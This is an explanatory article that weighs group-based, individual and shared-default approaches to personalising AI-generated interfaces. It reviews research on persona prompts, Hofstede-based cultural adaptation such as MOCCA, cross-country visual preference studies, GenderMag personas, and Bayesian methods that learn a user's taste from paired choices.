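# Whose preferences an AI-generated interface should serve: personas, culture and the risk of stereotypes

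## How an AI model builds an interface for a particular user

A generative interface is a screen whose layout, controls, colours and text an AI model writes on request. Designers normally fix all of these in advance, so everyone who opens a program sees much the same thing. A model can write a new screen for every request, so it can also write a different one for every user. To do this, it needs some information about what the user would like, and often it has only a label, such as the user's age or occupation. It is an open question whether a screen should follow that label, the individual user, or neither, and the research on it is recent and rather limited.

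Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment at Warsaw University of Technology, reported in *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*. They asked o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to design a chat window for contacting a support service, with options to add photos and share a location. They made the request twice, describing the user once as a typical student interested in new technologies and once as a senior member of the academic staff. Both users had smartphones.

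The student's version had vibrant colours, small text fields, all its navigation squeezed into one toolbar, and a language switch labelled "EN/PL". The academic's version had neutral colours, larger text, a more spread-out layout, and a switch labelled "English/Polish". Sawicki and colleagues thought these differences suited the two groups, though they found the student's small type harder to read and its abbreviations ambiguous, and noted that the academic's screen had no way to adjust the text size. But they did not show either screen to a student or an academic, so they were relying on their own idea of what students and academics like.

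Earlier in the study, three experts scored 27 mock-ups without knowing which model had made each one. Three models had each made three versions of three kinds of screen. The experts checked whether the requested elements were there, applied ten standard usability rules, and rated readability and appearance. Three chat screens that o3-mini-high made from the same prompt scored 71%, 63% and 51% of the maximum. With that much variation, some of the contrast between the one student screen and one academic screen made later could be due to chance. It is unlikely that all of it is, because every difference runs in the direction the descriptions would suggest. An experiment with 800 generated websites (see "What models assume from a user's age, gender or profession") provides a much larger test.

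### Personas, stereotypes and cultural contextualisation

Designers used descriptions of this kind long before language models. In the 1990s, the software designer Alan Cooper introduced the persona, a short description of a typical or imagined user that guides a design. In Sawicki and colleagues' account, a team gathers information about the people who will use a product, then condenses it into an idealised user the whole team can keep in mind.

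A persona prompt gives a model such a description but can easily leave out the research behind it. The Warsaw prompts described each user in a line and included no findings about real students or academics. The model relied on associations from its training data to turn "student" into vibrant colours and small text fields. Those associations may be accurate, but the procedure does not check them.

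A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that someone applies to a person just because they belong to it. It can be true on average and still be wrong for a particular user. Suppose that senior academics generally read large type more comfortably. A system that relied on this would give large type even to a professor who has excellent eyesight and likes dense screens. The generalisation can serve as a reasonable persona when a team designs one product for many people, but it becomes a stereotype when a system applies it to one user despite having better information about them or being able to ask.

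Cultural contextualisation means fitting an interface to the conventions, language and expectations of the culture in which people use it, including date formats, reading direction and how formally it addresses the reader. Sawicki and colleagues reported gaps in cultural contextualisation, but they used the term more narrowly, to refer to the lack of emoticons in the student's chat window. They regard emoticons as a staple of apps for young people. They did not compare users from different countries. They also did not ask any students whether they missed the emoticons, so their criticism of the model is itself an untested generalisation about young people.

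### From request to rendered page

An AI model builds an interface from a request. The Warsaw prompts were specifications. In the one for a management dashboard, the researchers told the model to act as a programmer and an expert in graphical interfaces, listed the statistics to display, required Polish and English versions, and asked for a single file containing all the code. They deliberately left the appearance open. In a chatbot, the request may be only a few words. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that turned the prompt "History of time keeping devices" into a dark-themed page with a scrolling timeline of six eras, each with its own generated pictures.

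The model receives system instructions before the user's request. The provider writes these instructions, and users do not normally see them. Google's version states the goal, gives guidelines for planning the page, includes worked examples, and ends with a large technical part on formatting, tools and common errors. It also has a short section on style. When Leviathan and colleagues replaced that section with a more detailed one specifying colours and fonts, the pages followed the new style, including in their generated images and icons. The provider can thus set the look of every page with a few lines, before the model considers anything about the user.

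These instructions also affect quality, though modestly. Leviathan and colleagues compared the full instructions with a minimal set that explained only how to use the image tools and produce a valid page. Pages made with the full set scored 1553 on the Elo scale, which converts wins in paired comparisons into points, and pages made with the minimal set scored 1496. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means raters would choose the page made with the full instructions about 58% of the time.

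The system normally adds any information it has about the user at this stage, as more text. The language model takes in the instructions, the user information and the request as one long input and produces the code that is likely to follow. A line saying that the user is 67 can therefore change the type size on a page about fractals, even if the user never asked for larger type. This is an example of implicit personalisation, in which a model changes its output because of traits that it inferred and that the user never asked it to use.

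The model writes the interface as code, using HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for its behaviour, such as what happens when someone presses a button. Google's system can also use a search engine and an image generator. Small programs then repair common faults, and the user's browser displays the result. The process often takes a minute or two, although users can start using a partly finished page after about half that time.

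Some products give the model less freedom. In what Leviathan and colleagues call a templated interface, the model picks ready-made widgets from a fixed library and fills them in. ChatGPT appears to work more like this. OpenAI said in a press briefing that its models generate visual answers from a library of components (Wheatley, 2026, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*). This limits personalisation, because a model that assembles components can vary only what their designers allow, while one that writes all the code can change anything about a page to suit a user it takes to be a student.

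### Where the information about the user comes from

The simplest way to tell the model about the intended user is to describe them in the prompt, as someone did in the Warsaw example. The user, or a company deploying the model, can also write a profile of facts or preferences once, and the system then adds it to later requests.

Stored memory takes less effort from the user and gives the system more information. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an article on the June 2026 update, explains that the early system relied on strong signals, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past conversations and compiles memories without the user's instruction. The 2026 version bases the whole memory system on this process and also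 revises entries over time, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

Users can check some of this. ChatGPT now writes a summary of what it has stored, which the user can read, correct and add to. The user can also give it instructions about which topics to bring up. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a related feature that lists the information behind a personalised answer and lets the user edit or delete it. Reece (2026), a blogger who went through the stored ChatGPT memories, says that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, store memories in text files, which makes them fairly transparent.

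The remaining source is inference from cues, which are anything that helps a model infer who the user is, such as a stated age, a name, a hobby, the language of the message, or an item in memory. In an example from OpenAI, a user mentions living near San Francisco and later gets local suggestions, which few people would object to. Choosing a colour scheme based on a user's first name is the same kind of inference, but it is much less certain and harder for the user to catch. Unlike a saved fact, a guess that the model makes from the wording of the current message may leave no entry that someone can delete.

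### Generated screens in everyday products

This work has moved quickly from research into ordinary software. OpenAI introduced a feature called Intelligent UI with its GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Paying users got the feature first, and the rollout to free accounts began the next day. ChatGPT can now mix text with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working tools such as calculators, bill splitters and games. It can choose the format automatically, still answering in plain text when that works best, and users can ask for a more interactive version of any answer. In one example Wheatley reports, a user asked for a lamb roast plan and got a recipe that recalculates the ingredients when the number of guests changes.

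The release note describes these screens as a format that fits the user's question. It does not mention ChatGPT's memory, although both features belong to the same product. The examples in OpenAI's article on memory concern the content of answers, such as which flash trigger suits a particular underwater camera or which sights in Singapore suit someone who photographs wildlife. A ChatGPT screen whose layout or colours depend on remembered facts about the user is technically possible, but these documents are not evidence that OpenAI has built one.

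The best evidence that people like generated pages comes from the Google study, though its design limits what one can conclude. Leviathan and colleagues took 100 random prompts from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbot answers, and dropped eight of them. For each remaining prompt they prepared a generated page, an ordinary chatbot answer with headings and lists, a plain-text answer, the top Google search result, and a page custom-built by a freelance web developer. Two raters then gave a pairwise preference for each pair of versions, marking the left one, the right one or neither as better.

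Raters preferred the generated page to the formatted chatbot answer in 82.8% of comparisons, and the chatbot answer in 13.9%. On a second set of prompts, all requests for information, they preferred the generated page 90.5% of the time. When comparing it with a developer's page, they preferred the developer's in 50% of cases and the generated one in 35.3%, with no preference in the rest. The researchers count these ties as successes when they say their pages are at least comparable with expert work in half of all cases. Raters saw finished pages, so the wait of a minute or two did not count against the system.

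*Personalization Of Information Systems* (Pott, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes generative interfaces as code that a model builds while the program runs, from the user's needs, preferences and context. The Google comparison varied only the request. Raters judged pages made for other people's prompts, and no page was tailored to the rater who saw it. The average of 82.8% is therefore good evidence that a generated page beats a block of formatted text for most people, but the comparison didn't test whether a page adapted to its user beats one that everybody gets. An average can also hide a good deal of disagreement among users, which the section "The case for learning each person's preferences" discusses.

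The Google study does show that some of the faults found in Warsaw are out of date. Sawicki and colleagues ran their tests in January and February 2025, and some of their mock-ups had send buttons that did nothing. Leviathan and colleagues found output errors in 29% of the LMArena pages written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from about the same time, and in none of those written by Gemini 3. Better code does not solve the other problem in the Warsaw study, because a current model can build a flawless toolbar for an imagined student and still be wrong about what students want.

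### Whose preferences may count

In a case like the lamb roast, the same person requests the screen and uses it, but in many other cases these are different people. Two other parties also have a say in the result.

The people who use an interface may not share the purpose, or the often particular taste, of the person who asked for it. In Warsaw, for example, researchers wrote the prompts for screens meant for students and academics. ChatGPT's Pages, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, create the same situation on a large scale, because a user can turn a conversation into a page with interactive content and share it with collaborators. If the model drew on memory to write such a page, it would use the memory of the user who asked for it, and the page would suit that user's habits better than the readers'.

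The designer is whoever decides how the parts look and behave, whether by drawing components or by writing style instructions. Designers sometimes have good reason to overrule the other parties. For example, small type on a crowded toolbar may please the person who ordered it and many of its users, but exclude people who cannot read it.

The provider, the company that runs the model, wants satisfied users, but it also wants fast generation, a recognisable style and frequent use. When OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model more personal in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) pointed out that the changes could increase both people's reliance on the product and its access to their lives. A user may welcome a screen that suits them well, and the provider may welcome it because it makes leaving harder.

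The main disagreement is about what the people using an interface want and how a system should find out. The group view is that an interface should follow the conventions and typical preferences of the user's culture, age group or profession, because these are available before the system has learned anything else about the person. The individual view is that it should follow the particular user's preferences, learned from what that person says, chooses and corrects. The shared-design view is that everyone should start from the same well-made default and make any changes themselves.

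## The case for adapting interfaces to groups and cultures

People who favour adapting interfaces to groups doubt that anyone can design a screen for everybody. Whoever designs it chooses the colours, the menus and the amount of text on a page, and tends to choose what looks normal in their own culture. In *Extending HCI Principles to Other Cultures and Countries*, a set of lecture slides on human–computer interaction, Reinecke writes, "We design technology for WEIRD users", meaning people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. On this view, the shared default already suits one group, the one its makers belong to.

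According to *Knowing What a User Likes* (Reinecke and Bernstein, 2013), the bare look of Google's search page helped it lead in most Western markets. In South Korea, it long ran a distant second to Naver, a local rival whose pages are fuller and more colourful, as Korean sites often are. The paper offers design as only one possible reason for the difference. Companies usually respond to such differences with localisation, which means translating the text and changing the date format for each country but leaving the layout alone. This does little for people who have lived in several countries, such as an Indian who has spent years in Belgium and has to pick either the Indian site or the Belgian one.

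Adapting the whole design by hand is expensive. Reinecke and Bernstein (2007) experienced this with imbuto, a program for agricultural advisers in Rwanda. Cultural adaptation made the program more efficient to use, but took so long that the cost was prohibitive. They therefore proposed software that would adapt itself.

The other part of the argument concerns the cold start, when a system knows almost nothing about a new user. A system that waits to learn the user's preferences may make a poor first impression, because people judge the look of a web page within a fraction of a second. But a new user can say where they live in a few seconds. Reinecke and Bernstein (2011), in *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces*, asked users only where they lived, where they had lived before, and for how long. They meant the answers to produce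 a decent first screen, which the user and the system could then correct.

### From national scores to design rules

A program needs numerical measures of culture to adapt a layout to a country. Most researchers in this field took them from Geert Hofstede, who compared IBM employees in 40 countries between 1967 and 1973 and later extended the comparison to 74 countries and regions. Hofstede described culture as a "collective programming of the mind", a definition that Chessum, Liu and Frommholz still used as their starting point in *A Study of Search User Interface Design* (2022).

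Hofstede gave each country a score, roughly from 0 to 100, on five dimensions. Power distance is how much people accept unequal power. Individualism is how much they look after themselves instead of relying on a close group. Masculinity covers competitiveness and how sharply a society separates men's and women's roles. Uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with ambiguity, and long-term orientation is a readiness to save and work for distant goals. The model later gained a sixth dimension, indulgence. Critics object that Hofstede equated culture with nationality and based the scores on the staff of one company (see "How much a group label says about one person's preferences").

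Around 2000, Marcus and Gould connected these dimensions to web design. In *Are You Cultured?*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the designer Aaron Marcus argued that a site for people who accept hierarchy should have more structure and give more prominence to leaders and official seals. Panama scores 95 on power distance, and the site of its technological university showed the university seal and monumental buildings with no people in them. The Netherlands scores 38, and a Dutch university's site showed students.

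Marcus's example of a culture with distinct gender roles has aged badly. It comes from Japan, which scores 95 on masculinity. The web portal Excite ran a separate site for Japanese women, coloured pink, with articles on cosmetics and cooking, while its regular Japanese site covered business, stocks and cars. A designer who copied this approach would be assuming that women are not interested in business or stocks.

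Marcus chose these sites to illustrate the rules, and they show what designers in each country made, not what visitors liked. The rules don't fully fit existing sites either. Burgmann, Kitchen and Williams, in *Does culture matter on the web?* (2006), compared banking and education sites in Germany, Greece and the United Kingdom, and found that some features matched the dimensions and others contradicted them. Marcus and Baumgartner, in *A Visible Language Analysis of User-Interface Design Components and Culture Dimensions*, called it an open question whether Hofstede's findings explain the differences between corporate sites.

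### How MOCCA chose a layout

Reinecke and Bernstein collected the published rules and built them into MOCCA, an online to-do list. They chose a to-do list because users supply the content themselves, so someone else's text or pictures would not affect their reactions to the interface.

MOCCA first works out what share of their life a user has spent in each country. It multiplies each country's scores by that share and adds up the results:

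user's score on a dimension = sum over countries of (months lived there ÷ age in months) × country's score

Suppose a 30-year-old has lived for 15 years in China, which scores 80 on power distance, and 15 in the Netherlands. Their score would be 59, which MOCCA treats as medium because it is within 10 points of the world average of 55. With 20 years in China and 10 in the Netherlands, the same person would score 66 and count as high. MOCCA then uses each label to choose a version of one or more features. The main rules, leaving out the medium versions, are as follows.

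| Feature | Dimension | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Power distance | Tree menu, to-dos in a list | Flat menu, to-dos as icons |
| Buttons | Power distance | Appear when the mouse passes over | Always available |
| Error messages | Power distance | Friendly, with a suggestion | Strict |
| Colours | Individualism | Many | One uniform scheme |
| Saturation | Masculinity | Pastel | Bright, high contrast |
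| Help | Uncertainty avoidance | Short tips | A wizard that stays on screen |
| Information shown | Long-term orientation | Little until the user clicks | Everything, with large coloured icons |

Translating a cultural dimension into an interface feature leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In their 2013 paper, Reinecke and Bernstein offer a sample rule that users with low power distance should get a complex interface. Yet in MOCCA, a high power distance score keeps all the buttons available, which they say makes the screen more complex. So it matters a good deal whether the rules predict what people choose.

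Reinecke and Bernstein tested MOCCA's predictions with 105 people: 30 in Zurich, most of whom had lived in several countries, and 30 Thai, 24 Swiss and 21 Rwandan students. Each participant assembled a to-do list from paper parts, choosing one of three versions of each feature. Random guessing would predict 33% of these choices correctly. MOCCA predicted 61% correctly for the multicultural group, 60.8% for the Thais and 56.8% for the Swiss.

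MOCCA predicted the Rwandans' preferences correctly only 24.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, it expected them to like many colours, but they most often chose a single uniform scheme. The researchers had used Hofstede's score for East Africa as a whole because there was none for Rwanda, and few of the studies behind the rules had looked at African countries. When they replaced the failed rules with what most participants in each country had chosen, accuracy rose to 54.2% in Rwanda, 65.8% in Thailand and 60.4% in Switzerland. This is probably the study's best evidence for the group view. Participants in each country largely agreed on at least six of the eight features, so there were national preferences even where Hofstede's scores led to the wrong predictions. However, all the participants were university students or were recruited on a campus, and students in one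 place may agree more than their compatriots do.

### Did people work better with the adapted version?

In the 2011 experiment, Reinecke and Bernstein measured the performance of 41 people of 25 nationalities who lived in Switzerland, all students or graduates aged 20 to 38. Each person did three short tasks with MOCCA's American version and three equivalent ones with the version MOCCA generated for them. About half started with each version, and nobody knew which was which. Both versions were in English.

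Participants took an average of 215 seconds with the adapted version, 22% less than the 276 seconds they took with the American one. They also made 69% fewer errors with the adapted version, about 0.7 per person instead of 2.4. Most participants (66%) preferred the adapted version, 29% preferred the American one, and the rest were neutral.

These are large gains for three questions about where someone has lived. But the comparison cannot show that culture produced them, because nobody tried a version made for someone else. Reinecke and Bernstein acknowledge that participants might have liked another person's version just as much. The American version was also an unusual baseline. The United States has the highest individualism score of any country, 91, so its screen had very few colours, and colour was what people praised most often in the adapted versions. The American version also nested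 projects inside categories and showed only the main details of each to-do until the user clicked. In the last task, looking up a due date, 12 people needed only one click with their adapted version, compared with one person using the American version. A flatter list that shows more detail may be quicker for that task, regardless of the user's culture.

Participants' preferences also fit this explanation. Of the 22 Westerners, 68% preferred their adapted versions, compared with 74% of the 19 Asians and Latin Americans, a difference of about one person in groups this small. The gap should have been much larger if cultural distance from the United States mattered most.

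### Visual taste in 43 countries

In *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World*, Reinecke and Gajos (2014) asked people directly about their preferences instead of using Hofstede's scores. On a website for online experiments, 39,975 volunteers gave about 2.4 million ratings to screenshots of 430 websites. Each person saw 30 screenshots for half a second each, rated their appeal from 1 to 9, and then rated them all again. A program scored every site for colourfulness, from 1 to 9, and for visual complexity, from 1 to 10. To compare countries, the researchers used 18,448 people from 43 countries and left out anyone who had lived abroad for six months or had a parent of another nationality.

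Across all participants, appeal was highest at a complexity of 4.2 and a colourfulness of 6.1. The peaks for individual countries varied widely, especially for colourfulness. Appeal peaked at a colourfulness between 3.6 and 4.4 in Finland, Russia, France and Germany, 6.1 in the United States and 7.6 in Macedonia. For complexity, the peaks ranged from 2.5 in Russia to about 4.8 in countries such as Mexico and Chile. Neighbouring countries often had similar tastes.

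Preferences also differed by education, gender and age. The preferred level of colourfulness was 6.9 among people who had not reached high school and 5.0 among those with doctorates. It was 6.3 for women and 5.8 for men. People over 50 preferred slightly more complex pages than people under 40, with a peak of 4.7 against about 4.2. The education figures support the neutral colours that the model in the Warsaw experiment chose for a senior academic. The age figures count against assuming that older people want sparser pages, although the study did not test whether they prefer larger type.

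The study reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Highly complex sites scored far below those at the peak (d = 2.0), and very simple ones scored closer to it (d = 0.6), though the study's graph gives lower values of 1.4 and 0.4. For colourfulness, d was 0.8 for the most colourful sites and 0.3 for the least. These figures measure differences between websites rather than between countries. If clutter had a large effect on everyone, that would support a tidy shared default.

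Colourfulness, complexity, age, gender, country and education together explained 7% of the variation in ratings. When the model also included the individual site and rater, the figure rose to 47%. Group differences in taste are therefore real, and easy to detect with this many participants, but they account for little of what one person thinks of one page. The ratings also capture only first impressions, from volunteers who could follow English instructions. In the country analysis, 60% of the participants were from the United States or Britain.

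### Personas written from research

At its best, the persona tradition uses research on groups to improve one product for all its users, rather than to design a separate screen for each group. GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a good example, and *Gender-Inclusiveness Personas vs. Stereotyping* (Hill, Haag and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works.

GenderMag starts from five ways people differ when they use software: why they use it, how they gather information, how confident they are with computers, how they feel about risk, and how willing they are to tinker with unfamiliar features. Studies have found average differences between women and men on all five. For example, women are more likely to read up on a problem before acting, and less likely to tinker. GenderMag turns these findings into four personas. Tim has the traits most common among men, and Abby has the traits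 found among women that differ most from Tim's. The other two, Patricia and Patrick, have the same traits as each other.

A design team picks one persona and goes through a task step by step, asking at each point whether that person would know what to do and would do it. If the only way to find a button is to click around, the persona Abby will probably miss it. When teams at three American companies checked their own software this way, they found inclusiveness problems in 25% of the features they examined.

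Abby could herself be seen as a stereotype: a risk-averse woman who lacks confidence with computers. The method's defenders reply that it relies on her traits, not her gender. Patricia and Patrick have identical traits to make that point, and a man who dislikes tinkering benefits from the same fixes as Abby. Hill and colleagues also tested whether the persona encourages stereotyping. They showed 86 people in Germany and the United States a description of Abby with either one photograph of a young white woman or four photographs of different people, including men. Some participants also used the persona to evaluate a word processor.

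On seven-point scales, participants rated Abby 4.5 for traditionally feminine traits and 3.6 for masculine ones. Other studies had found averages of 5.0 and 4.9 for real women. Her ratings for warmth and competence fell between the usual ratings for women and for men. The researchers conclude that people stereotyped Abby less than they stereotype real women. This is encouraging but not decisive, because her description says she has little confidence with computers, which alone could lower her masculine score. The extra photographs made no difference to any of these ratings. But when participants were asked to name friends unlike Abby, 37% of the friends named by the four-photograph group were women, compared with 26% in the other group, so those who saw four photographs were somewhat readier to see that many women are not like her.

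### Personas and pages written by language models

Researchers soon tried giving this work to language models. Huang, Kanij and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Adaptive User Experience with Generative AI*, used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They worked with a charity that runs health and wellbeing events, surveyed 37 people about its website and interviewed four. From the survey they wrote three personas by hand. Jack represented retired people who wanted larger text and simple layouts. Linda represented users aged 26 to 35, mostly of Chinese background, who liked plenty of content and vibrant colours. James represented young students from Asian backgrounds who preferred a single colour.

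ChatGPT then wrote a page for each persona. Linda's and James's pages followed their stated colour preferences. Jack's had no colour theme and used plain links where the others had buttons, though nobody in the survey group had asked for that. The researchers suspected that the model had associated an older man with web pages from a few decades ago. When they gave ChatGPT all three personas and asked for one page, it blended their tastes into light green-yellow buttons.

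This small study shows what research adds to a persona and where a model can still go wrong. James, the persona based on real students, wanted one colour, whereas the Warsaw model assumed that a student would want vibrant ones. But the researchers judged for themselves how well the three pages suited their personas, and they do not report asking retired users about Jack's page.

In *Guiding AI-Assisted persona generation with Hofstede's cultural dimensions*, Avis, Nocco and colleagues (2025) had a generative model write personas from national scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, hoping to represent different cultures without stereotyping them. Experts in user experience and interface design judged whether the personas were credible and coherent and whether they reflected the dimensions accurately. The researchers concluded that generative AI can be a valuable tool for this work.

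The last criterion is a problem, because a persona can match the scores and still misdescribe the people. MOCCA applied its scores for Rwanda correctly, and the error was discovered only because Rwandan students made their own choices. An expert in interface design can check whether a persona is consistent with a high power-distance score, but only members of the culture can say whether they recognise themselves in it. The accuracy of models' information about cultures is a separate question (see "What models assume about a user's culture").

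### What the group view has to show

The most useful missing experiment would have users from each culture try every version without knowing which is which. Thai users, for example, would try the Thai, Swiss and American versions. Adapting to culture helps if each group does best with its own version, but if everyone does best with the same one, the designers have found a better default.

Adapting interfaces to groups must also work better than giving everyone the same design, which is a stronger baseline than chance. In Reinecke and Bernstein's choice test, a medium level of on-screen guidance was the most common choice in Thailand, Rwanda and Switzerland, so a single setting would have served all three. But most Thais chose many colours, while most Swiss chose a uniform scheme. Adaptation is worthwhile only for features like colour, where groups' preferences differ, and only if the people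 who use the screens, rather than experts, confirm the benefit.

Even a successful guess based on a user's group may not stay useful for long. Reinecke and Bernstein expected the speed advantage to shrink as people got used to either version. They also gave MOCCA an editor for correcting its guesses and a way to learn from mouse movements, but they turned off its ability to refine its guesses during the speed test. The experiment therefore does not show how soon a system should switch from relying on a user's country to relying on the user's behavior.

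## The case for learning each person's preferences

Supporters of the individual view think a system should rely on a user's country, age or job as little as possible. They argue that people in any group differ too much for a label to serve them well. They also doubt that asking people to describe their own taste would solve this, because people know too little about it in advance. Someone may ask for a minimal screen but, when shown two screens, pick the busier one because it is easier to browse. Supporters therefore think the system should show people screens and learn from what they choose.

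This argument is stronger for generated interfaces than for ordinary programs. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, point out that nobody can provide settings for a screen that does not exist yet. What a system learns about the user from one screen therefore has to carry over to the next. The cold start is a problem here too, because few people would rate hundreds of screens before using a product. Peng and colleagues wanted a process for interfaces about as brief as YouTube Music's, which asks new users to pick five artists they like.

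### Twenty people and 600 pairs of screens

To find out how much people disagree, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce four versions of a phone screen from each of 100 written descriptions. This gave six pairs per description, or 600 in all. Twenty people each judged every pair, which took them between two and a half and four hours. They chose the better screen, with no ties allowed, and said whether it was a little or much better.

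The participants ranged from students who had taken one introductory course in interface design to people with design jobs. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same data, described all twenty as professional designers. Either way, they knew more about design than most users do.

On average, two participants chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement. This is low, but the task was harder than the one in the Google study, since it is easier to agree that a page is better than a block of text than to agree on which of two competent pages is better.

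Agreement also depended on the type of screen. It was highest for forms, at 72%, and between 66% and 68% for lists, phone diallers and search pages. It was only 54% to 57%, barely above chance, for media players, cameras, login screens and pages of terms and conditions. The login result is surprising because login screens seem to leave designers little freedom. A single good design would satisfy most people for forms, so personalisation would add less there.

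Low agreement does not prove that people have different tastes. If two versions are about equally good, people may choose more or less at random, which lowers alpha just as much. Some participants did change their choice when they saw the same or a similar comparison again. Distinguishing taste from random choice requires knowing whether the same person keeps choosing for the same reasons.

### The reasons people gave

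Thirteen of the twenty participants came back to explain their choices. Peng and colleagues picked the 106 pairs that had split the group most evenly, 10 to 10 or 11 to 9, showed each person their earlier choices, and asked for a short written reason. They could change their answers, but kept 92.7% of them. This suggests that most choices were not random, although seeing an earlier answer probably encourages people to stick to it.

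The researchers sorted the 1,378 explanations with GPT-5's help and found four recurring considerations: how much imagery a screen has, whether it favours readability or visual polish, whether it is simple or complete, and whether its theme is light or dark. People often noticed the same feature but disagreed about whether they liked it. For a screen offering a paid upgrade, for example, half preferred the light version and half the dark one. For a Bible app, half liked the decorative pictures and half wanted a plainer layout focused on the task.

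People also weighted these considerations differently. Two participants liked imagery, but one wrote mostly about readability and the other about polish. Another two liked imagery and polish but disagreed about whether a screen should be simple or complete. A system can therefore only partly predict a person's other preferences from one of them, which is a problem for any short profile.

The best evidence for stable tastes comes from comparing people's scores across different requests. The researchers repeatedly split the requests into two random halves and correlated people's scores in one half with their scores in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's relative positions stayed exactly the same. The correlation was 0.92 for readability against polish, 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, 0.68 for imagery and 0.53 for colour theme. The colour figure is the least certain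 because typically only seven people had written enough about colour to be included. These correlations are based on the reasons people wrote, and someone can give the same reason every time without choosing consistently.

### How eight answers become a prediction

A few answers are not enough to build a model of somebody's taste from nothing. Peng and colleagues get round this by treating a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users. Each earlier user d has a weight π(d), and the weights add up to 1. At the start they are all equal. For a pair of screens x, the probability that the newcomer gives answer c is the weighted average of what the earlier users would do:

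p(c | x) = Σ π(d) × p(c | x, d)

Here, p(c | x, d) is the probability that earlier user d would give that answer, and Σ means adding up over all earlier users. When the newcomer answers, the system updates every weight by Bayes' rule, which favours the people who were most likely to answer the same way:

new π(d) = π(d) × p(c | x, d) ÷ p(c | x)

Suppose there are only two earlier users, each with a weight of 0.5. Given a choice between a light screen and a dark one, the first would choose the light screen with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3. The newcomer chooses the light one. Multiplying each user's weight by their probability of making that choice gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which add up to 0.55. The first user's weight rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or 0.73, and the second's falls to 0.27. In the real system, each answer moves the weights less, so the first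 user's weight would rise to about 0.62 in this example.

With only eight questions, it matters which ones the system asks. It chooses the pair that it expects to tell it most about whom the newcomer resembles. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the weights, H(π) = −Σ π(d) log π(d), which is largest when all the weights are equal and zero when one person has all the weight. The expected gain from a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

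gain(x) = H(π) − Σ p(c | x) × H(new π after answer c)

The sum runs over the possible answers. In the example, the entropy starts at 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It would fall to about 0.85 bits if the newcomer chose the light screen and 0.76 if they chose the dark one, so the expected gain is about 0.19 bits. If both earlier users had been equally likely to choose the light screen, the answer would have provided no information, and the system would have looked for a pair on which they differed more.

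The system then has to judge screens that nobody has rated. For each new pair q, it finds the 100 most similar-looking pairs in its bank of earlier judgements and combines the answers that earlier users gave:

score(q) = Σ w(j) × Σ π(d) × c(d, j)

The first sum runs over the similar pairs j, and w(j) is larger when pair j is more like the new pair. The second runs over the earlier users, and c(d, j) is user d's answer, from −2 to 2 depending on which screen they preferred and how strongly. The sign of the total predicts which screen the user will prefer. The method doesn't need to name a preference such as "likes dark themes", so it can in principle pick up tastes that people have no words for.

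### Did the eight answers help?

Peng and colleagues first tested the method on their own data. They treated each of the twenty participants in turn as the newcomer, used the other nineteen as the bank, and predicted the newcomer's choices on 120 pairs they had set aside. The method was right 61.12% of the time with no answers from the newcomer and 62.05% of the time after eight answers, a gain of about one correct prediction in 120.

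So nearly all of the method's advantage comes from what the earlier users have in common. Before it had any data on the newcomer, it beat UIClip, an existing program for scoring interface designs, which scored 56.46%. With eight of the newcomer's choices, it also beat the best rival method by about two points. GPT-5.2 did worse when given the same eight choices and asked to predict the rest. It scored 56.78%, or 57.98% when it first summarised the choices in a written guide to the user's taste.

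More data from each person helps somewhat. In their 2025 paper, Peng and colleagues trained a separate model on 360 judgements from each participant. These models were right 60.16% of the time, compared with 57.45% for a single model trained on everybody's judgements, which had twenty times as much data. This is reasonable evidence that individual taste exists and that averaging loses some of it. But few users would make 360 judgements to improve accuracy by less than three percentage points.

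Systems could also still gain plenty from learning shared taste. The reported rates at which slight and strong preferences matched the majority's choice imply that about 70% of all judgements did so. A system that always knew the majority's choice would therefore do better than one that reached 62% with the help of personal answers. It would still be wrong about 30% of the time, and only knowledge of the individual could correct those errors.

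The results of the live study were more favourable. Twelve new people each wrote a short description of the interfaces they like, typically 28 words long, and judged eight pairs that the system chose for them. GPT-5.2 then generated phone screens for 20 new requests, and participants compared the results of four procedures without knowing which was which.

| How the system produced the screen | Comparisons won |
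|---|---|
| Written without any information about the user | 41.25% |
| Written from the user's own description | 47.5% |
| Chosen from 16 such screens by a model that had read the description | 50.9% |
| Chosen from the same 16 screens by the preference model, after eight answers | 60.35% |

Each figure is a procedure's record against all three of the others. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the set of participants at random, the preference model came first in 96.8% of the draws, so its lead does not depend on one or two participants who strongly favored it. Its lead over the third procedure in direct comparison is less convincing, because it came out ahead on only 12 of the 20 requests. If the two were equally good, it would do at least that well by chance about a quarter of the time.

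The third procedure was also a weak test of written profiles. Its instructions told the model to discard faulty screens, then prefer the best general design, and consult the user's description only when several screens were similarly good. The two selectors chose the same screen in just 23 of 240 cases, compared with about 15 expected by chance. This disagreement may come from differences in how GPT-5.2 and people judge quality in general. A model that put the user's description first might have done better.

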